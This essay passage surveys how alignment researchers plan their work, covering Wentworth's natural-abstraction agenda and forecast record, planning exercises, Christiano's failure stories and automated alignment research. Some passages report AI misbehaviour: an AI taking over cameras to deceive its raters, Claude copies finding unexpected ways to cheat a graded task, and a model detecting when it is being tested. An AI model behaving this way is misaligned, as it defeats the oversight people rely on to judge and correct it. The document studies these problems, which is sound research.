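However, a model isn't readable just because its neurons are. Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of a model they tested, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic. inneratom-ai (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token, or piece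 of text, fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to Newsroom America's October 2026 report on the essay.

The new findings count against Wentworth's example more than against his argument. He says that researchers must discover the right units by looking, which is what these researchers did. He once thought that networks were bound to be hopelessly tangled, but he had changed his mind by 2023, partly because of biology. Mutations connect genes more or less at random, yet the gene networks that survive are full of structure that people can understand. If neurons are mostly readable, one step of his route becomes easier.

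Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" when the text is about either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the writer of one of the Gospels. The neuron has a clear job, but the job concerns a word, and the program and the writer share only that name. Wentworth had raised this problem with language models in the comments on *The Plan − 2024 Update*. A statistical pattern linking the words "human" and "dog" doesn't show how the pattern relates to actual humans and dogs, so he prefers to study networks that generate images. Other researchers replied that text is also closely tied to the world, and that images are messier.

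### Objections to the route

One reader of the 2025 update doubted that human values are natural concepts for an AI. Love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be natural only for minds built like ours, and how people revise their values on reflection may also depend on having such a mind. Another reader answered that a humanlike mind would help an AI have a concept but wouldn't solve the separate problem of pointing at it. An AI that learns to predict people also has a use for the concept of love, whether or not it loves anything. This argument is weaker for values that people would reach only after long reflection, because the AI has no examples of them to learn from. Wentworth can fall back on corrigibility, but he has said only that it may be a natural concept.

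A second reader thought retargeting the search made no sense, because a mind's values are spread messily through it. Suppose you want to edit a person alone on an island for fifty years so that they spend much of that time on one hard problem in number theory. An edit might hold their attention for ten minutes, but eventually they will ask why they are doing this. An edit that stopped them from asking would probably also damage the curiosity they need to solve the problem.

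Someone else defended the idea by pointing out that people can plan for goals they don't have, and that these plans aren't much worse than the ones they make for their own goals. People who solve a problem by splitting it into smaller ones constantly redirect the same machinery. The critic accepted this for short periods and, after some hours of thought, became a little more hopeful about longer ones. The defence shows that a search can be easy to redirect, but retargeting also requires the new goal to last while the AI learns and changes, and nobody in the exchange had a way to achieve that. Wentworth treats the existence of a general search as an assumption, and says his research would still produce much better interpretability if that assumption were false.

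The reader who doubted that love is a natural concept for an AI also thought the theory generalises from too few cases, and compared it to the habit Francis Bacon criticised of leaping from a few particulars to the most general laws. The same reader complained that natural latents lump individual objects together with categories such as "tree". The critic of retargeting agreed, and said that asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for a strong economy.

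The examples may also be a biased sample. Wentworth and Lorell ask why technical box-and-line diagrams describe so many systems so well. One commenter replied that people draw diagrams only of what they can follow. Nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need far too many arrows. In defence, Wentworth says that he and Lorell test their mathematics on many ordinary physical systems. That is the right kind of test, but several weeks of applying natural latents to fluids in 2024 produced nothing notable.

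### The record of forecasts

Because Wentworth treats plans as predictions, and publishes them every year, readers can check them.

| Year | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Better than even odds that the plan works in time | He put them below 50% in 2024 |
| 2021 | A workable paradigm within about 5 years, probably shared by the field | He had largely given up on the field by 2024 |
| 2021 | Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions by mid-2022 | None by December 2022 |
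| 2021, published in 2022 | About 8 years in all: 3 for the core theory and 5 to make it work in practice | In 2025 he was still looking for core theory |
| 2022 | 40% chance that the field converges within 1–2 years on decoding networks' internal language | He reported no such shift in 2024 |

The missing algorithms were an early sign of trouble with the theory-practice gap, the work needed to make a correct theory work in a real system. In 2022 Wentworth and a colleague tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid, and basically failed. A small experiment with an image-generating network went well. He spent much of the rest of the year on conferences and training other researchers. Theory was progressing faster than he had expected and practice more slowly, which he recognised as a possible sign that the theory was becoming less connected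 to reality.

Natural latents, the main result of 2023, fixed what Wentworth saw as the biggest flaw in his earlier mathematics, its poor handling of approximation. He and Lorell then spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside a network. They hoped the edits would match human concepts better than those made with existing tools. They tried the easiest and hackiest option at each step, expecting to learn something even if it failed. The editor didn't work very well and taught them little, and Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake".

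When a reader asked how this fitted with the 2022 success, he said that the two experiments had worked about equally well. The 2022 experiment had seemed successful mostly because his standard was low. He had been satisfied if an edit moved anything in a natural way, but the editor had to do things like move one person's head.

His odds fell in 2024 mainly because he stopped expecting the rest of the field to join in. His rule about other people had allowed him to rely on their help because he did predict it, but the prediction was wrong. He and Lorell now expected to do more of the work themselves, and estimated that they needed to become three to four times more productive to feel on track. He thought working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole area has the equivalent of one to ten full-time workers.

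In 2025 the two were looking in physical systems and trained networks for what they call the next foothold. In physical systems, natural latents determine what information a summary should contain, but not how to represent it or what laws connect one summary to another. In trained networks, the two want to learn how a network stores the structure of its environment before they know what that structure is.

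For networks, they expect to need singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings. One commenter objected that the basic theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting, while real training moves by small steps. Finding a solution with 1,000 parts takes time exponential in 1,000 if the parts are useless until all are in place, but exponential only in 50 if training can pick them up in useful chunks of at most 50. So what a network learns depends on the path training takes to a solution, and the basic theory leaves out that path.

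The record supports one of Wentworth's claims about his method, that the work stays relevant when the target changes. This is a modest success, because research that hasn't yet worked in practice can stay relevant to almost any plan.

### His AI timelines, two years on

At the end of 2024, Wentworth gave two timelines, depending on whether reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 would lead to AI that can improve itself in general ways without human help. His best guess was that they wouldn't. In that case, he expected such AI to take around ten years and require another advance as large as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He also thought an AI winter, a slump in progress and investment, was likely "in the next year or so". If his guess was wrong, he thought self-improving AI was probably two to three years away.

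No AI winter has come. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) describes capabilities improving exponentially, and perhaps accelerating somewhat as developers use AI to build AI. Wentworth forecast a winter if the excitement about AI was overblown, so the lack of one counts against its being overblown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he had been 60% confident that it was overblown, and had given a winter by now a 70% chance if it was and a 5% chance if it wasn't. Two years without a winter should lower the 60% to about 32%.

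The faster timeline runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge. Wentworth thought any good outcome on it would probably require handing much of alignment research to AI, and that people's understanding would then be the main limit. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents found better ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception, than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. But each failure had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress. Wentworth is worried about problems where people can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

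In 2021, Wentworth wrote that once AGI (roughly human-level AI) was 18–24 months away, he would change strategy and build something from the best understanding available. If the faster timeline is right, that point had passed by mid-2026. In his 2025 update, he still plans to focus on theory "until very late in the game". That update is his latest as of early December 2026, though he usually posts around the end of the year.

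## How complete plans fail, and other ways to choose research

Most of Wentworth's forecasts were too optimistic. Raymond Arnold, who runs planning workshops, has watched people make the same mistake several times in one sitting.

### Assumptions chosen because the plan needs them

Arnold's exercise uses *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the rules of each level are spelled out in word blocks that the player can push. Players normally solve a level by moving things and seeing what happens. Arnold asks them to write a complete plan before they move, give each step a probability, and try to solve the level on the first attempt. Where they don't know how something works, they write down two or three guesses.

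Three junior alignment researchers did this with him, one at a time. Two were new to the game and got through the first couple of levels before reaching a harder one, and the third had played before. Each studied the level, decided it looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true. When the plan failed, they did the same with a second assumption they wouldn't normally have believed, and then with a third, again giving each about 70%. All nine predictions were wrong. If the predictions were independent and well calibrated, the chance of that would be 0.3⁹, or about 2 in 100,000. Counting only each person's first prediction, it would be 2.7%.

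A later group included more experienced people, several of them pessimists, and did better. One produced a correct plan at the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of their chance of success. A third estimated about a 50% chance three times and failed each time, which would happen to a well-calibrated person about one time in eight. That person had expected surprises, but was shaken by how different the surprises were from anything they had imagined.

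A puzzle can be harder than research because its designer wants to mislead the player, but easier because it certainly has a solution and players know when they have found it. One commenter pointed out that the researchers' logic was therefore valid: if the level has a solution, and there is none without the assumption, the assumption must be true. Their mistake was to think they had ruled out everything else. If any one of ten beliefs about the level could be the wrong one, they should have given the first one they suspected a probability closer to 10% than 70%. In alignment, nobody can be sure that a solution is within reach.

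Another commenter spent hours on the game's final level with a plan that was complete except for one obstacle that looked impossible to pass. The solution was a completely different route. Someone with a conceptual hole in an otherwise finished alignment plan can easily make the same mistake of trying to fix the plan without looking for a different one, because the hole looks like the only thing left to solve.

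Some commenters thought the exercise encouraged perfectionism, because few real plans work the first time and a researcher who insists on one that does will throw away good ideas. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, had made a similar complaint about the field, saying that nobody had clearly explained why training an AI to make people smile was certain to fail rather than just likely to. Another reader argued that if abstract reasoning about unfamiliar things is so unreliable, people should also distrust arguments for disaster. That is fair in general, but the junior researchers all erred in one direction, towards whatever would save the plan.

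The warning sign is an assumption that the planner believes only because the plan needs it. Planners can guard against this by estimating how likely the assumption is separately from how useful it would be, preferably before the plan depends on it. Armstrong did something like this when he compared his own optimism with that of the Dartmouth organisers. Arnold has more confidence in researchers who list their core assumptions and work out what they would do if each were false, though he admits he has no great prescription.

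### Boundaries in the wrong place

A plan can also divide the problem badly. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth retells a conversation about an imaginary company where one team makes a big pile of rocks and another makes sure that all the widgets "zorble". Somebody suggests that the teams can work separately as long as they consult each other about office space. Then a widget tester decides to clear away all the company's rocks and buy a giant resonator that will shake the whole building. Neither idea affects the office space budget, so the manager approves both without asking the rock team.

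Wentworth answers that the problem determines how it divides into parts, so planners have to discover the division rather than choose it. He thinks the history of AI fits this view, because researchers who wrote concepts into programs by hand mostly picked divisions that didn't fit, and their programs did worse than systems that found their own.

Planners have a strong incentive to assume that their steps are independent. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) considers a project with three steps and ten ways to attempt each. If the steps are independent, there are 30 things to try, but if each choice affects the others, there are 1,000 combinations. In his experience, steps usually depend on each other to some extent.

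A planner has to divide the problem before understanding it, so the first division is a guess. One sign of a bad guess is that people keep assigning an awkward question to a neighbouring step, as Armstrong did when he left the problem of detecting consciousness to the symbol grounding step. Another is that every part passes its own test but the whole plan doesn't work.

The remedy is to test the parts together early, while the boundaries between them are still easy to change. Steinhardt suggests replacing a difficult component with a version that cheats, for instance by looking up the right answers, to see whether the rest of the system works. For example, researchers could test Armstrong's method of combining preferences by writing out one person's preferences by hand, instead of waiting for an AI to find them in a brain.

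### Plans that no result can correct

When an experiment fails, researchers tend to conclude that the idea doesn't work. Steinhardt objects that they may have tried only 0.1% of its possible versions. He is right, but the same argument lets people keep a bad idea forever, because they can blame every failure on the version they tried.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and that each version of a sound approach has a 5% chance of working. If ten versions fail, the chance that the approach is sound drops only to about 37%. If the approach instead fails one experiment that a sound approach would pass 80% of the time and an unsound one never would, the chance drops to about 17%.

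A plan has this problem if its author can't name a result that would make them abandon it. The remedy is to look for tests that a sound approach should pass and, when an approach fails one, to ask whether other versions would fail for the same reason. Steinhardt once spent months on different approaches to a problem before he saw that they all had the same flaw, though he had the data to see it within a couple of weeks. The lack of such a test is probably also why Wentworth and Lorell learned so little from their failed image editor.

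### Testing the doubtful step first

Steinhardt used to do the easy parts of a project first, and often had to scrap the whole plan when he reached the hard part. He now starts with the step where he expects to learn the most per hour about whether the project will fail. Before this change he had made little progress for over a year. Afterwards he finished a project every four months on average, although he partly credits other changes.

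In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If he learns of a failure only at the end of a task, he should do the easy one first. That gives him a 10% chance of saving 240 minutes, worth 24 minutes on average, whereas starting with the hard one gives him a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, worth 18. If failure can show itself at any moment, he ranks the tasks by their failure rate:

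rate = −ln(chance of success) ÷ time

The easy task scores 0.21 per hour and the hard one 0.23, so the hard one goes first. A quick check before the real work is even better. He downloads a few thousand examples and reads some of them before preparing a whole dataset and training a model on it.

This approach works better than refining a complete draft when one step could make the whole plan fail and somebody can test that step with little effort. It still needs a list of steps, so it works well on a rough draft. It works badly for steps that can't be tested until the AI is finished. Suppose a step has a 10% chance of success, but nobody will know the result for 20 years. Its failure rate is about 0.12 per year, compared with 0.45 for a routine six-month experiment with an 80% chance of success. The formula therefore puts the routine experiment first, even though the other step is far more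 likely to fail. Somebody has to invent an earlier test for the 20-year step, which may be a research problem of its own.

### Proposing a method and trying to break it

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, starts with one training method and looks for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he changes the method or drops it. He doesn't need evidence that the story will come true, and inventing one takes much less time than training a model and studying its behavior.

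One of Christiano's examples is an AI that predicts the camera footage each of its plans would lead to. People rate the footage, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. The AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that quietly gains control of the cameras and shows people something more attractive than any real future. Christiano then considers giving the raters AI assistants to point out what they missed. This fails if the AI's model of the world contains facts about events off camera that the assistants cannot extract.

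Some of the stories fail too. In one, an AI simulated the world atom by atom, which Christiano realised was impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But a less extreme version of the story avoided this problem, and he went back to looking for a better method.

A critic said that anyone could reject every method Christiano might propose by raising the general worry that nobody fully controls what a network learns. Christiano replied that a failure story has to describe how something bad happens. He gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method that no plausible story could break. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and only experiments would matter.

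His approach is better than a full draft at ruling out a bad method before anyone builds on it, but worse at showing whether a surviving method would fit with the rest of a plan. Its worst-case standard can also reject methods that would have worked in practice. ARC, as the centre is known, has since worked on a problem with a clearer test of success. It tries to estimate a neural network's average output from its weights more efficiently than by running the network on many random inputs, and it has an algorithm that does this for one simple type of network.

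### Iterating on current systems

Armstrong accepted trial and error when people can measure their progress. In *The Plan*, Wentworth doubts that alignment researchers can do that yet, which is the point of his remark about the glider and the moon. A company that measures the wrong thing can test many changes to its website without becoming profitable. Similarly, researchers can measure how aligned today's AI systems seem, but he doubts that improving those scores leads to much more capable AI that is aligned.

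He isn't against building things. He points out that people got from castles to skyscrapers through advances in materials and structural engineering, which they made by testing metals, beams and columns rather than just piling stone higher.

Iteration also fails when nobody notices the problem. Wentworth describes a person who believes they love something that actually makes them miserable. They tell an AI they love it and reward the AI for providing more, so further training makes things worse. Training on human ratings has a similar flaw, because it rewards an AI for hiding its mistakes from the raters. Wentworth adds that, even without help, developers will probably solve the problems that iteration can solve, so anyone who wants to make a difference should work on the others.

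The best reply is that gliders did lead to aeroplanes. The Wright brothers learned to control an aircraft by trial and error, and theory alone would have misled them, since the published aerodynamic tables were wrong and they had to build their own wind tunnel. Whether AI research can progress in the same way depends on whether today's methods keep working as the systems improve. So far they have done better than some expected. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a review of AI safety strategy published in parts that April, counts this among its reasons for optimism. Models were still bad at acting covertly without much prompting, and the reasoning they wrote out was still honest enough to be useful for monitoring. The reviewer concedes that the methods may not work on later models.

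The Wrights' example also supports Wentworth's argument, because they learned most of what they needed from kites, birds and the wind tunnel, and so made relatively few dangerous flights. Wentworth accepts that better ways of detecting problems could make iteration work where it now fails. Iterating works better than drafting a complete plan first when people can see the failures and survive them.

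### Using proxy tasks

A proxy task is meant to give researchers something they can measure today that should bear on the problem they care about, as the wind tunnel did for aircraft designers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now picks problems that it thinks must be solved for advanced AI to go well, and measures its progress on proxy tasks.

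*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet. The model could sometimes detect when it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less informative. Simple steering, which means adjusting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, worked better on this problem than more complex methods. A team that judged methods by how much of the network they explained might have preferred the complex ones.

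Nanda's approach works better than drafting a full plan when researchers can say why success on the task should carry over to the real problem. They can easily be wrong about that. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* says researchers can base a measurement on a false assumption without realising it. The commenter expects that some alignment experiments probably don't measure what the researchers think they do, though it is hard to know in advance which ones.

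### Handing the research to AI

Many people hope that AI will do the research, so that humans needn't plan every step. Wentworth expects people's own understanding to limit how much this helps. He compares people who hope for this to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. A better expert wouldn't help much, because the client doesn't know what to ask for.

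In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), the client could at least mark the answers. The task was to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher, as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the gap between the two models that the training recovered:

gap recovered = (trained score − teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's full potential − teacher's score)

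Two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude then worked for five days, or 800 hours in all, and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the nine copies shared a forum and started from deliberately vague directions. The gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the result on a production model.

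Anthropic concluded that automated research is already practical for problems whose outcomes a computer can grade, and that designing the tests is becoming the bottleneck. The copies of Claude also found ways to cheat that the researchers hadn't anticipated. In the later experiment on ten known alignment failures, the AI agents' methods transferred better. Their best method against deception stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit of the model's behaviour over long conversations.

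These results weaken Wentworth's objection for problems with a reliable score, where an AI can find methods that the people who set the problem missed. They weaken it much less for problems like Armstrong's, where most of the work is defining the score. So handing research to AI is better than having people draft a complete plan once someone has turned a step into a test that is hard to cheat.

### Asking organisations for a plan

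In 2022, OpenAI published its approach to alignment, which relied on training AI systems to help with alignment research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagreed with the approach but praised the company for publishing it. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, their colleague Rob wrote up their challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. They also asked readers to criticise OpenAI's plan, and *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* is one of the detailed responses.

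Yudkowsky argued that a world likely to survive would already have a written, public plan for alignment, and that the people responsible for the plan would be looking for its flaws themselves. His critics answered that the Wright brothers had no plan that would meet his standard, and that a successful effort probably wouldn't follow any existing plan closely. Yudkowsky accepts that trial and error usually works, but he thinks alignment is an exception because people may not survive the first serious failure.

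Calls for plans became more urgent as expected timelines shortened. In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published a post titled "What's the short timeline plan?" In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd observes that people have offered fairly complete plans for controlling AI and for interpretability, but he regards these as support for alignment and still wants a plan that goes all the way to an aligned AI. He welcomed a proposed contest for such plans.

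AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a complete plan for governments, written as a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but doesn't predict that it will happen. *Introducing Plan A* suggests using the plan as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, people can ask where the proposal would eventually lead and whether that is as good as this plan. A complete draft can be useful in this way even if nobody follows it.

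*Have we already lost?* assesses a plan that people largely followed. As its author understood it in 2024, the AI safety community would first buy time, mainly through companies' voluntary promises to stop if tests showed danger. It would then get useful research from AI systems that were safe enough to use and made people two or three times as productive. Finally, it would turn that research into technical and political solutions. The last step got the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it.

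By April 2026 several parts had gone wrong. According to *Have we already lost?*, many companies' policies didn't mention ending the deployment of a dangerous model, and Anthropic, which had pioneered such promises, had greatly loosened its own. AI was advancing fast enough that coding could be almost fully automated by 2028. None of the ambitious technical programmes, including ARC's theory and the attempt to reverse-engineer networks, had had major success. The US administration openly opposed AI safety. The author also worried that most of the field's talent now worked at Anthropic, which would be a problem if the company was wrong about something important. One commenter called that an exaggeration.

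The plan seems to have needed the assumption that voluntary promises would be kept. Its supporters thought that halting AI was infeasible and that they couldn't solve alignment without AI's help, so they needed another way to gain time. The improvised last step was more of a conceptual gap, and having less time made it harder to fill. Still, the reviewer doesn't think the community has lost. Another commenter attributed the plan to the people around Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and said that others in the field had deliberately worked to keep different plans going.
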